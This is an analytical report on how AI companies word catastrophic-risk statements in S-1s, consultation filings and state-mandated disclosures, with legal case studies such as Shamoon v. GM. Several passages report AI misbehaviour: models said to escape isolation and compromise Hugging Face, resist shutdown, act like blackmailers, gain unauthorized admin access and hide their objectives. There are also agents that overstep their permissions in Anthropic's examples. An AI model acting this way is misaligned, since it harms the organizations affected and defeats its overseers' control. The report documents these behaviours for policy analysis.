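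Warnings also protect the company that gives them. Under a 1995 statute, a listed company is generally not liable to private investors for a forecast that turns out wrong if it identified the statement as a forecast and added meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. This safe harbor does not cover initial public offerings or private companies. Courts have developed a similar doctrine that does apply to initial public offerings, under which specific warnings can keep an optimistic forecast from being misleading. A lawyer drafting an S-1 therefore has good reason to include a risk when in doubt.

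A warning gives little protection if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2018 Google discovered that a software bug had exposed the private data of users of its social network, Google+. Its parent company, Alphabet, then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risk factors, which described such exposure only as something that could happen, had not materially changed. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, allowed investors to sue over this. In 2023 it ruled similarly against Facebook, which had warned that outsiders might misuse its users' data when it allegedly knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already done so. The Supreme Court heard Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question, so the Ninth Circuit's approach still applies in California.

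In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models bypassed the controls that isolated them from the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If a developer told investors after such an event only that its models "could" escape its control, it would have the same problem as Alphabet and Facebook, because it would be describing something that had already happened as a mere possibility.

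Federal law also limits what a company may say in public around an offering. Before it publicly files a registration statement, it generally may not offer the shares to the public, and the SEC interprets "offer" to include publicity that stirs up interest in them. After filing, it can talk to investors, but written offers have to follow the rules for a prospectus, the official sales document. A breach, which lawyers call "gun-jumping", can delay the sale or give buyers a right to their money back. In 2004 *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's first offering, and Google then added the whole interview to its prospectus.

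These limits should lead executives to give fewer interviews around an offering and stay closer to the wording of the S-1. Although a warning about extinction does little to promote the shares, a lawyer may worry that a dramatic account of what AI can do will look like promotion. Any gap between interviews and filings should then narrow because the interviews become milder. The limits cannot explain why OpenAI's June 2023 filing left out extinction, since the company was not selling shares to the public at the time.

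### California, New York and Connecticut

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, prohibits a frontier developer from making "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models" or about how it manages that risk, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models: large developers)*. Frontier models are those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety framework.

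On its face, the ban also covers statements outside official documents, including those in podcasts and consultation filings. A company might invoke petitioning immunity if California sought a penalty over a filing. It also has a defense if its statement was reasonable under the circumstances and made in good faith.

California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. This threshold is much lower than extinction. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. A company that reports a catastrophic risk under this definition has described it as foreseeable, which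 would help an injured plaintiff in a negligence case.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek it. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, that is 0.2 percent of a year's sales. Lawmakers lowered the proposed maximum from $10 million in the same round of changes that added the good-faith exception, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature.

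A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, objects that the ban rewards silence, because a company that never discusses catastrophic risk in interviews cannot mislead anyone about it there. The commenter suspects that the incentive to stay silent is strongest for views that go against prevailing opinion. The good-faith exception weakens this objection because it protects sincere and reasonable warnings.

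SB 53 also prohibits large developers from staying completely silent about risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. California exempts these internal-use summaries from public-records requests, but the exemption does not itself prevent a court from ordering a company to produce its own copy in a lawsuit. The commenter's point therefore applies mainly to voluntary statements, including consultation filings and interviews.

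New York's amended Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) describes its requirements for frontier developers, which resemble California's. Developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and send the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments. They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. They must also not make materially false or misleading statements in what they submit.

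According to Pao and colleagues, Connecticut's SB 5, enacted in 2026, requires large frontier developers to give their officers and directors a quarterly summary of anonymized internal reports of catastrophic risk. If a disaster later causes the share price to fall, investors could use those summaries to argue that the company's leaders knew their public account of the risk was false. An injured person could also use them to seek punitive damages.

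Congress could still override the state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft in June. In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) described a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws but would give developers a federal duty of care. President Trump's December 2025 executive order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. In October, American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) listed California, New York and Illinois as states that had enacted frontier AI laws. The securities rules are mostly federal, so they would survive if Congress displaced the state laws.

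California is also using older laws. On November 16, 2026, its attorney general sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. The complaint alleges that OpenAI had "assured the public" it was running its experiments under strict control. According to Xinhua, the complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The court has not yet ruled on these allegations, which accuse OpenAI of saying too little about danger.

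### How investors tested Cruise's statements

The robotaxi case, *Shamoon v. GM*, shows how plaintiffs use one record to challenge another. GM owned most of Cruise, which was valued at about $30 billion in 2021. From 2021 to 2023, executives at both companies told investors that Cruise's cars were "fully driverless", had reached "Level 4" autonomy and were safer than human drivers.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, had insisted on approving everything that went to the media. After he and other executives learned of the dragging, Cruise gave reporters talking points that said the car had stopped on impact. It also allegedly gave them a video that ended before the dragging began.

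Cruise also left the dragging out of a written report it had to give the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, says the report had to cover events before, during and after the crash. Employees had tried to show NHTSA the full video on a call that morning, but technical problems stopped the dragging from playing. They sent a complete copy later that day, but Cruise did not correct the written omission in another report ten days after the crash. In November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false record to influence the investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine and meet conditions for three years in exchange for a deferred prosecution.

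California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits on October 24, 2023, and Cruise publicly acknowledged the dragging the same day. Two weeks later, Cruise recalled its fleet. GM's shares fell 2 to 5 percent after each of three disclosures, and investors sued in December. In March 2025, Judge Kumar decided which claims could go ahead. At this stage, a judge assumes the investors' factual allegations are true.

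| Statement | What investors compared it with | Kumar's decision |
|---|---|---|
| "Fully driverless" | Remote staff often helped the cars | Dismissed, because the companies had explained that it meant no driver in the car |
| "Human out of the loop" | The same remote help | Plausibly false, but dismissed for lack of evidence that the speaker knew |
| "Level 4" | An engineering standard for automated driving | Allowed against Cruise, Vogt and its chief operating officer |
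| Safer than a human driver | Crashes and erratic driving | Dismissed, because investors offered no comparable facts about human drivers |
| Press statements after the crash | What Cruise's executives knew | Allowed against Cruise and Vogt |

The "Level 4" claim survived because the term has a definition. Under the standard published by the engineering society SAE, a Level 4 car must do all the driving within the conditions it is designed for and bring itself to a safe stop if something goes wrong. Investors alleged that remote staff had directed the cars 2 to 4 percent of the time and that cars often stalled in traffic. They had not supplied the figures needed to show that the bolder-sounding claim about human drivers was false.

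Whether executives stayed in the case over the "Level 4" statements depended on what they knew. Vogt had allegedly received briefings on serious safety problems and monthly reports on how often remote staff intervened. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, chaired Cruise's board and received general updates, but Kumar found nothing to show that she knew the facts that made "Level 4" false. A quarterly report like the one Connecticut now requires could be used as evidence that an AI company's directors knew such facts.

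In February 2026 Kumar dismissed the remaining claims against GM and its executives because the GM defendants had not made the statements at issue, which said Cruise was ready to run a commercial robotaxi business. Paul, Weiss, which represented GM, gives this reason in *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026), and Bloomberg Law's *GM, Executives Escape Investors’ Claims Over Cruise Robotaxis* (2026) gives the same one. In late May the investors asked Kumar to let them sue as a class, according to the timeline in Law360's *Shamoon, et al v. General Motors Company et al*. The rulings so far concern which claims may proceed and do not decide whether Cruise defrauded anyone.

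### What lawyers advise

Pao and colleagues, partners at the law firm Cooley, use the Cruise case to advise AI companies. They recommend that a company send all its statements about AI through one review process, use each technical term in the same sense for regulators, investors and the public, and record the factual basis for each claim before making it. They also recommend checking statements for words such as "all", "every" and "fully", which can turn a general message into a claim that a court can test. For public statements, they consider plain, nontechnical language safer than terms with a statutory or industry definition.

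They write that the court used the regulators' record as its benchmark for Cruise's public statements, but that record played a smaller role in Kumar's opinion. She measured "Level 4" against the SAE standard, and inferred what the executives knew from allegations about internal reports and from an outside law firm's investigation. The regulators mattered mainly because the permit suspension made the dragging public, and because Cruise had withheld the full video from some of them, which made an innocent explanation harder to believe.

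The Cooley article is still direct evidence that lawyers urge AI companies to word their statements with lawsuits in mind, which supports the third premise of the liability explanation. But it appeared in June 2026, after the filings of 2023 and 2025, and it does not discuss voluntary responses to government consultations. Most of its examples are overstated reassurances, so a company could follow the advice without removing any warnings.

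The number of suits is also modest. Pao and colleagues cite a count of 16 AI-related securities class actions in 2025, up 7 percent from 2024. Law360 (2025) examined nine rulings on motions to dismiss such cases and found that the cases were no more likely to survive than the average securities suit.

### Three ways to be consistent

If a company's leaders warn of catastrophe in interviews, muting the risk claims in its government filings widens the mismatch between the two. Muting them could make the filings consistent with mild investor documents, but OpenAI had no S-1 or 10-K to match in June 2023.

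A mismatch between two public statements is also a weak basis for a shareholder suit. Investors have to show that they lost money when the truth came out, and Kumar noted that the information must "in a practical sense be new". If a chief executive has discussed extinction on television, investors can hardly claim that a later document revealed it. They have a better case if the company said one thing publicly while knowing another privately, as Cruise allegedly did. A press report of an allegation may not be enough to inform the market, though. Four days after the crash, *Forbes* reported a politician's claim about the dragging, but Kumar did not treat that as disclosure, partly because Cruise had declined to confirm it.

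Toning down risk claims in interviews would at least make a company's public statements more consistent, and a company preparing to sell shares has other reasons to do it. But plaintiffs could still use old recordings, and the company would still have to list material risks in its S-1 and publish risk assessments under SB 53.

Disclosing more about risks in every document is the approach most consistent with securities and transparency law. Its main drawback is that it can help plaintiffs in injury lawsuits, for whom specific statements about products already on sale are the most useful. SB 53 has reduced the added legal risk of repeating those statements in a consultation filing, because large developers now have to publish much of the same information. If fear of creating evidence was an important reason companies softened their risk claims, large developers' filings should have become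 franker since January 2026 about the dangers SB 53 covers.

A cautious lawyer may still prefer that the company put its warnings in the documents where the law requires them and leave them out of consultation filings. Securities and transparency laws mostly allow that omission but can punish a false reassurance, so a filing drafted with these laws in mind would omit dangers without claiming that the technology is safe.

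## What the companies' consultation filings say about risk, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI has written to US agencies at least five times since 2023, both before and after the administration changed and the lawsuits began. It described danger more explicitly in 2024 than in 2023, and hardly at all in 2025. Anthropic, Google and Meta answered the same White House request as OpenAI in March 2025, so we can compare companies that faced much the same law at the same time.

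### OpenAI's filings of 2023 and 2024

In its June 2023 comments to NTIA, OpenAI reserved its gravest language for "future generations" of models and used it to argue for registration and licensing. The company suggested that developers might need a license to create a model likely to be more capable than those already shown to be safe, and compared this to licensing in air travel, banking and drug manufacturing. It suggested that suppliers of computing power might need licenses too.

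OpenAI wrote mostly about precautions when it discussed its existing products. It listed the automated tests it ran, including tests for "content related to self-harm". That phrase could be more useful to an injured plaintiff than the whole passage on licensing, because it is evidence that by June 2023 OpenAI had recognized self-harm as something to measure in models people were already using.

OpenAI's leaders had been blunter in writing three weeks earlier. On May 22, Altman and two co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote of "the possibility of existential risk" in *Governance of superintelligence*, a post on the company's website. A plaintiff can use a website post as easily as a filing, so fear of leaving a written record is a poor explanation for why the June comments don't mention extinction.

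The next filing, OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024), used stronger language about risk. Anna Makanju, the company's vice president of global affairs, addressed the filing, dated February 2, to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. She described OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a procedure for tracking "catastrophically dangerous risks from current and future AI models". The framework covered cyberattacks, persuasion, models acting on their own, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

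Makanju also reported a test of GPT-4, which OpenAI was selling. OpenAI had given biology experts and students tasks related to creating a biological threat. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. OpenAI found that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift", which was too small to be conclusive.

Altman's public statements were becoming milder. In Davos that January, he predicted that human-level AI would change the world "much less than we all think". OpenAI was therefore writing about catastrophe to an agency in stronger terms than its chief executive was using on stage.

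On March 27, OpenAI (2024) answered an NTIA request about models with open weights, the learned numbers that anyone can download. The company used the word "catastrophic" eight times but hedged it heavily. It called the future presence of such risks "inherently uncertain", noted that scholars disagree about them, and wrote that it could neither rule them out nor be certain they were imminent. It also promised not to release a model it rated "High" or "Critical" for risk unless safeguards brought the rating down to "Medium".

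The same filing contains an unusually specific statement about products on sale. OpenAI wrote that hackers working for foreign states had abused GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 "to assist in cyberoffensive operations", and that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt them. The disclosure helped OpenAI's case, because a company can cut off abusers only if it has not given away the model's weights.

OpenAI also changed how it described the GPT-4 biology study. In February it called the result inconclusive, but in March, less than eight weeks later, it wrote that the study had found "no significant marginal risk". Failing to find a clear effect does not show that there is none, so the March description is more reassuring. The liability explanation predicts this kind of change, since the new wording leaves a plaintiff less to quote. Between the two statements, a California senator had also introduced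 SB 1047, a bill that would have let the state sue developers over catastrophic harm. But a lawyer worried about misleading statements would have preferred the February wording, and the drafter may simply have dropped the qualification to fit the study into one sentence.

### Four answers to one request

The White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) collected material for its AI Action Plan in early 2025, and Anthropic (2025) submitted a response on March 6. Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, showed "concerning improvements" in its ability to support aspects of biological weapons development. It had found this in its own tests and confirmed it in exercises with the American and British AI safety institutes. It expected "powerful AI", which would match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, as early as late 2026 or 2027.

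Anthropic did not mention extinction in its filing. It came closest to the risk of losing control of AI in the last item of a list of security recommendations, which asked for a study of what might ensure "sufficient control over and security of highly agentic models". Amodei had been more direct in February, when he criticized an AI summit in Paris for neglecting security and named the autonomous behavior of powerful systems as a danger alongside misuse. In the filing, Anthropic stated the danger of misuse plainly but softened the danger of losing control.

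Lehane (2025) signed OpenAI's reply a week later. The reply does not contain the word "catastrophic". Its closest approach to a warning about OpenAI's own technology is a mention of national security risks "exacerbated by frontier models (e.g., cyber, CBRN)", in a list of things the government could help companies with. Lehane was more direct about DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor, writing that its models "more willingly generate how-to's for illicit and harmful activities".

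Sixteen days before Lehane's letter, OpenAI released a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new product, for its research tool deep research. In it, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but it left this finding out of the letter. Anthropic had published a similar finding in a system card ten days before it wrote to OSTP, and repeated it in its filing.

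OpenAI's position on risk, however, was little softer than Altman's own. In February 2025 Altman published *Three Observations*, a mostly optimistic essay about the economics of AI, and Lehane's letter repeats all three observations almost word for word. The difference in how people at OpenAI described risk that spring was mainly between its policy staff and its safety researchers.

In its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), also dated March 13, Google complained that AI policymaking had "paid disproportionate attention to the risks". It accepted that bad actors can misuse AI, and asked the government to identify capabilities of the most advanced systems that "could raise national security risks" and to develop tests for them. Three weeks later, researchers at Google DeepMind published a long paper on how to prevent harms "consequential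 enough to significantly harm humanity". That April, Hassabis told the television program *60 Minutes* that he worried about misuse and about keeping control of systems as they became more autonomous, but Google's filing contains no comparable statement about control.

Meta gave its filing to Platformer, which quoted Meta's warning that export controls on open models would let Chinese companies embed "authoritarian values" in technology worldwide. The danger in that warning comes from restricting Meta's products. Given LeCun's views, Meta's silence on existential risk is weak evidence that the company softened its claims.

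### The filings since October 2025

Lehane (2025) wrote to OSTP again on October 27, two months after the Raine family sued OpenAI. Most of the letter is about electricity. It refers to "the risks posed by frontier AI systems" without naming any that OpenAI's own models might create. Ten days later, OpenAI described the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic" in a post on its website.

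The next large consultation was about AI agents, systems that take actions such as sending email or running code. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the NIST office formerly called the US AI Safety Institute, published its request in the Federal Register (2026) on January 8. CAISI warned that security risks from agents might affect public safety and asked for concrete examples and case studies.

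Anthropic (2026) answered on March 9 with a kind of harm that NIST's existing guidance does not cover. A working agent that nobody has hacked or misused can still do damage while acting within its permissions. Anthropic gave three examples:

- A user tells an agent to delete last month's emails and all emails from one person. The agent deletes everything in either group, when the user meant only that person's emails from last month.
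- An agent without access to email passes on a message by editing a calendar invitation.
- An agent barred from the personnel system works out employees' salaries from budgets and offer letters.

Anthropic pointed out that NIST had once been closer to covering this. An April 2024 draft of its guide to generative AI risks mentioned misaligned goals and deceptive behavior by AI systems, but NIST dropped both from the final version that July.

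Several other companies addressed the same problem. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a review of more than 80 substantive comments, notes that Microsoft also found that the government's definitions of a security incident did not fit cases in which an authorized agent causes harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, acknowledged in its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) that agents can "generate unpredictable behaviors".

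These answers are franker than those of March 2025, but the harms they describe are smaller. In January Amodei had published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay about the dangers of powerful AI, including systems that turn against their makers. Anthropic's filing instead gives examples involving email, calendars and salaries.

| Date | Author | Addressee | Strongest statement of danger | About a current product? |
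|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 12, 2023 | OpenAI | NTIA | Future models may "pose significant risks to public safety" | No |
| February 2, 2024 | OpenAI | NIST | "Catastrophically dangerous risks from current and future AI models" | Partly, but it found at most mild help from GPT-4 |
| March 27, 2024 | OpenAI | NTIA | Catastrophic risks are uncertain but OpenAI cannot rule them out | No, though it reports that hackers abused GPT-4 |
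| March 6, 2025 | Anthropic | OSTP | "Concerning improvements" in support for biological weapons work | Yes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| March 13, 2025 | Lehane for OpenAI | OSTP | Frontier models worsen national security risks | Names none of its own |
| March 13, 2025 | Google | OSTP | Advanced systems "could raise national security risks" | No |
| October 27, 2025 | Lehane for OpenAI | OSTP | "The risks posed by frontier AI systems" | Names none of its own |
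| March 9, 2026 | Anthropic | CAISI | "Harmful actions for reasons unrelated to compromise or misuse" | Agents in general |
| March 2026 | Frontier Model Forum | CAISI | Agents can "generate unpredictable behaviors" | Agents in general |

All nine filings went to US federal agencies. Filings in London or Brussels would make a useful comparison, because a company's knowledge matters less in European product liability law. If companies wrote more frankly there about the same models in the same months, that would support the liability explanation.

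### Two attempts to measure the filings

Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, counted uses of the word "safety" in the March 2025 filings. He reported that OpenAI and Google each used it once, in submissions of more than a dozen pages, and that Meta never did. He found that Anthropic used it only to refer to the AI Safety Institute, and he compared the company's talk of national security to the peanut butter in which a dog owner hides a pill. Newton disclosed that his boyfriend works at Anthropic.

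The count for Google is right, but OpenAI's letter contains "safety" three times, once in the name of the AI Safety Institute and twice in a recommendation about international standards. This hardly changes Newton's point, since none of the three describes a danger. But counting "safety" is a poor way to measure how much a filing says about risk. OpenAI used the word more than ten times in its October 2025 letter, mostly to ask for fewer legal obstacles to safety testing, and described its models' dangers no more fully than in March. Counting "catastrophic" is a better measure. That word appears eight times in OpenAI's March 2024 filing and in neither of its 2025 letters.

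*The People Have Spoken*, a larger Harvard study by Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), analyzed all 10,068 responses to the White House. The researchers read 45 closely, including those of 16 large technology companies, and had a language model sort the full set. The model gave each response up to two of six labels, such as "accelerationist", "national security hawk" and "safety advocate". The researchers discarded 485 responses as unserious or too vague, which left 16 from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and venture capital firms, and 9,318 from everyone else.

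Researchers concluded that advocacy for safety was largely absent from the industry's responses, with Anthropic a notable exception. They classed OpenAI, Meta and Amazon as accelerationists, who want rapid development with little regulation. Civil society groups stressed harm, accountability and legal remedies.

The sorting is rough. In an early check, two language models agreed on about 99 percent of the labels for type of organization but only about 85 percent for worldview. At that rate, the choice of model would have changed the worldview label of about 1,400 of the 9,583 responses that the researchers kept. Two models can also agree on a wrong label. The researchers corrected a few errors by hand but do not report how often the labels matched a human reader's.

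Carvão and colleagues told the model to label a response as a national security hawk's if it emphasized American leadership in international competition. The White House had asked how to sustain American dominance, so respondents were likely to get that label just for answering the question. A company that presented a danger as a security threat, as Anthropic did, could also get it.

The close reading has at least one error. It quotes Anthropic as warning that the theft of one advanced model could "collapse the export control regime", but Anthropic wrote that it could "significantly harm the entire export control regime".

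Neither analysis compares the 2025 filings with earlier ones or with what executives were saying elsewhere. Both show that most of the large companies wrote little about danger in March 2025, but not whether any company had softened its claims about risk.

### Whether wording followed the law or the government

One of the five predictions was that wording should change when legal exposure changes. OpenAI's wording changed most between March 2024 and March 2025, when the company dropped its discussion of catastrophic risk. By then Trump had taken office, but the Raine family had not yet sued OpenAI.

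The wording of the filings suggests that the new government influenced how the companies discussed risk. Lehane's letter opens by quoting Trump's executive order, then quotes Vice President JD Vance, who had told the Paris summit in February that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Google also quoted Vance and welcomed a shift away from attention to risk "under the new Administration". Anthropic praised Trump's energy policy.

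Legal exposure was changing too, however. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide, so OpenAI's lawyers had reason to expect similar claims well before August 2025. The person signing OpenAI's filings had also changed, from Makanju to Lehane. OpenAI's policy position had been shifting as well. It supported licensing in June 2023, but by March 2024, while Joe Biden was still president, it was praising the "voluntary innovation-friendly" approach of the AI Safety Institute.

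OpenAI wrote so little about danger in March 2025 that its October letter, sent after the Raine lawsuit, could not be much milder. This limits what can be learned about the effect of liability from the months after the lawsuit, which ought to be more informative than the earlier period.

Meta changed its argument the least, and had no need to change it, since it suited both administrations. Meta (2024) told the NTIA under Biden that open source "is the foundation of U.S. innovation and global technological leadership". A year later, as quoted by Carvão and colleagues, it told the Trump White House that open source AI "is the foundation of continued U.S. leadership".

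Anthropic's two filings make a cleaner comparison because the same administration received both. Between March 2025 and March 2026, several families sued AI companies over suicides and other harm, so legal exposure was rising across the industry. Yet Anthropic wrote more in 2026 about how AI systems can cause harm that no human intended. The biggest difference was that OSTP had asked how to keep America dominant, while CAISI asked about security risks. According to the Technology Policy Institute, CAISI's request covered the possibility that even an uncompromised model might cause harm by pursuing misaligned objectives.

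Anthropic's 2026 filing also offers little evidence that SB 53 would make large developers franker about catastrophic risk. It is franker about mistakes by AI office assistants, which SB 53 does not cover, but hardly discusses weapons or escape from human control.

OpenAI gave a government more detail when a politician asked about particular events. In 2026 Representative Greg Casar questioned the company about incidents involving its models that it had disclosed in July, and it replied in writing on August 31. Casar complained that OpenAI had not released the logs he wanted, but also wrote that the reply revealed "significant security errors" by the company and its software suppliers. Although the reply was correspondence with a congressman rather than a consultation filing, it was a written statement to government about a past event, where the liability explanation predicts the most caution.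 OpenAI was cautious about the logs, and it had already published much of what it did tell Casar.

NIST removed misalignment and deception from its guide in 2024, while Biden was still president. NIST sells no AI and faces no product liability claims, so writers can soften this language for reasons unrelated to lawsuits.

### Products on sale and distant futures

Anthropic's March 2025 filing contradicts the prediction that companies mute statements about current products more than statements about the distant future. Anthropic named a model on sale, a type of weapon and a worrying trend, but did not mention extinction.

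Repeating the finding carried less legal risk for Anthropic than it might seem. The system card was already public, so the filing revealed nothing new about what the company knew, and the same passage described Anthropic's testing, which would help it argue that it had taken care. A week later, OpenAI was in the same position but did not repeat its own finding. Both companies are based in San Francisco, had published their biological findings within the previous three weeks, and were writing to the same office. The law on using their statements was also the same, so it cannot by itself explain the difference.

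OpenAI had far more users, 400 million by its own account, which fits the prediction that companies with more exposure mute their risk claims more. But a biological attack could harm people who never used the product, and one attack could bankrupt either company.

Each company's requests to the government explain more of the pattern. Anthropic wanted the government to test advanced models and tighten export controls, and evidence that its own model was becoming dangerous supported both requests. OpenAI's story about hackers in March 2024 supported keeping control of models. Both companies wrote about DeepSeek's faults when they wanted help against Chinese competition. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek's R1 had answered most of its questions about making biological weapons.

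One pattern in Anthropic's 2026 filing does look like legal caution. The examples of harm concern "an agent" whose maker is not named, while Claude appears by name mainly in passages about safeguards. For instance, Anthropic reported that on the most complex tasks Claude stops to ask for clarification on 16.4 percent of turns. A plaintiff would find a story about an unnamed agent harder to use than a sentence about Claude. But CAISI had asked about agents in general, and Anthropic admitted that Claude "may not always stop at the right moments".

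### Requests for protection from liability

A company that asks the government for protection from lawsuits has reason to play down its products' dangers, even if it does not fear that anyone will quote the filing in court.

OpenAI asked for such protection twice. In March 2025, Lehane requested "liability protections" covering state rules on frontier model security, citing as an example SB 1047, which California's governor had vetoed the previous September. He acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could override state law. In October, a month after California enacted SB 53, he repeated the request and widened it to state laws on "security and safety".

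Google asked that responsibility for each step in making and using an AI system, and any liability attached to it, fall on whoever has most control over that step. It added that developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users". Platformer took this to mean that Google did not want to be held responsible if a future version of its Gemini model helped someone create a new pathogen. Google had held this position before the Trump administration but had expressed it more gently. In its comments to NTIA on open models, Google (2024) wrote only that "careful thought" should go into allocating responsibility when misuse occurs.

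Anthropic asked for no protection from lawsuits in either of its filings. In 2025 it proposed that developers be required to test their models if evidence showed critical national security risks. It also wanted companies to reach a common standard for disclosing information. Such a standard would ease the problem Ramakrishnan describes, because a company's quieter competitors would have to disclose as much as it does.

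Among the companies' own filings in the table, statements of danger are vaguest in the three where the company asks for relief from liability, and more specific or more serious in the other five. Eight documents from three companies are weak evidence, particularly since all three requests date from Trump's second term, but the pattern fits lobbying for relief better than fear of creating evidence. A company afraid of creating evidence should be guarded in every public document, while one that wants relief needs to be guarded mainly with the officials who could help it get relief. It can be franker in system cards and blog posts, as OpenAI was in February and November 2025.

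A company can seek relief from liability while acknowledging danger. The American nuclear industry won a statutory limit on its liability in 1957 partly because an accident could cost more than any company or insurer could pay. In the 2025 consultation, the venture capital firm True Ventures proposed a "SAFETY Act for AI", according to Carvão and colleagues. The original SAFETY Act limits lawsuits against makers of antiterrorism technology, so the case for an AI version also depends on taking a threat seriously. OpenAI and Google based their requests on competition with China, the burden of differing state laws, and developers' lack of control over users, none of which requires portraying AI as frightening.

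The 2026 CAISI consultation is a poor test of this idea because CAISI cannot change liability law. The main industry participants instead asked for better definitions and measurements (Anthropic) and voluntary guidance (trade associations).

Some passages suggest that the drafters were thinking about litigation and disclosure. Google complained that bad patents expose companies' "highly sensitive technical information to discovery". In March 2025 OpenAI asked for "strong protections" for information shared with the government, and in October it asked for an exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records, for sensitive technical data that companies share with CAISI. Such an exemption would make it harder for plaintiffs' lawyers to get the data from the agency, although they could still demand it from OpenAI in a lawsuit. It would also protect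 trade secrets and keep useful details from hackers, so the request does not show which of these OpenAI cared about most.

These requests suggest that public filings may also be mild because companies prefer to discuss danger with the government in private. Anthropic proposed classified and unclassified channels between AI laboratories and intelligence agencies. Under a voluntary agreement, CAISI has also tested several versions of Claude before release. Officials who read a mild public letter from such a company may already know a good deal about its models.

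The record lacks an account from anyone who drafted one of these filings or cleared it for a company's lawyers. The closest is the remark by the OpenAI employee known as Roon that colleagues were fitting their message to its audience, but Roon did not mention lawsuits. Earlier drafts with the lawyers' comments would be better evidence, but attorney-client privilege would probably keep the comments confidential.

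## What AI companies tell investors about risk

An S-1 is probably the most legally exposed document in which an AI company describes danger. Buyers of the shares can sue if it omits a material risk, and an injured person can quote the risks it discloses. The chief executive and most of the directors must sign it, which helps a plaintiff seeking punitive damages show that the company's leaders knew what it contained.

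Anthropic warned in its S-1, made public on October 26, 2026, that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nineteen months earlier, the company had told the White House that one of its models was getting better at supporting biological weapons work, but had not mentioned extinction.

### Anthropic's S-1

*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) counts 93 pages of risk factors in a 335-page document, or about 28 percent. Many of the factors cover ordinary business problems, such as keeping key staff, finding enough computing power and depending on a few large customers.

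Anthropic's sentence about extinction is heavily qualified. *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the company as writing that people inside and outside it had raised concerns about what sufficiently advanced AI could do without appropriate safeguards, particularly if someone misused it or let it operate with a high degree of autonomy. Anthropic did not write that the company itself feared a catastrophe. An injured person could use the sentence to prove that Anthropic knew of the concern, but it is weaker proof that the company shared it. Amodei's interviews would be stronger evidence that it did. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent.

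Anthropic was more direct about its existing products. It told investors that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could give "meaningful assistance" to people trying to develop chemical or biological weapons. It added that its safeguards were "incomplete" and that people had already got around them. In the imagined lawsuit over a poisoning, statements like these hurt the company most.

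Anthropic also warned that misaligned models, whose aims differ from what people intended, could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic said AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways resembling blackmail and had tried to resist being shut down. Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and reached a person's private information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

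According to Nolan, Anthropic wrote that its models had become better at circumventing some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". The models also do a growing share of the company's safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect it.

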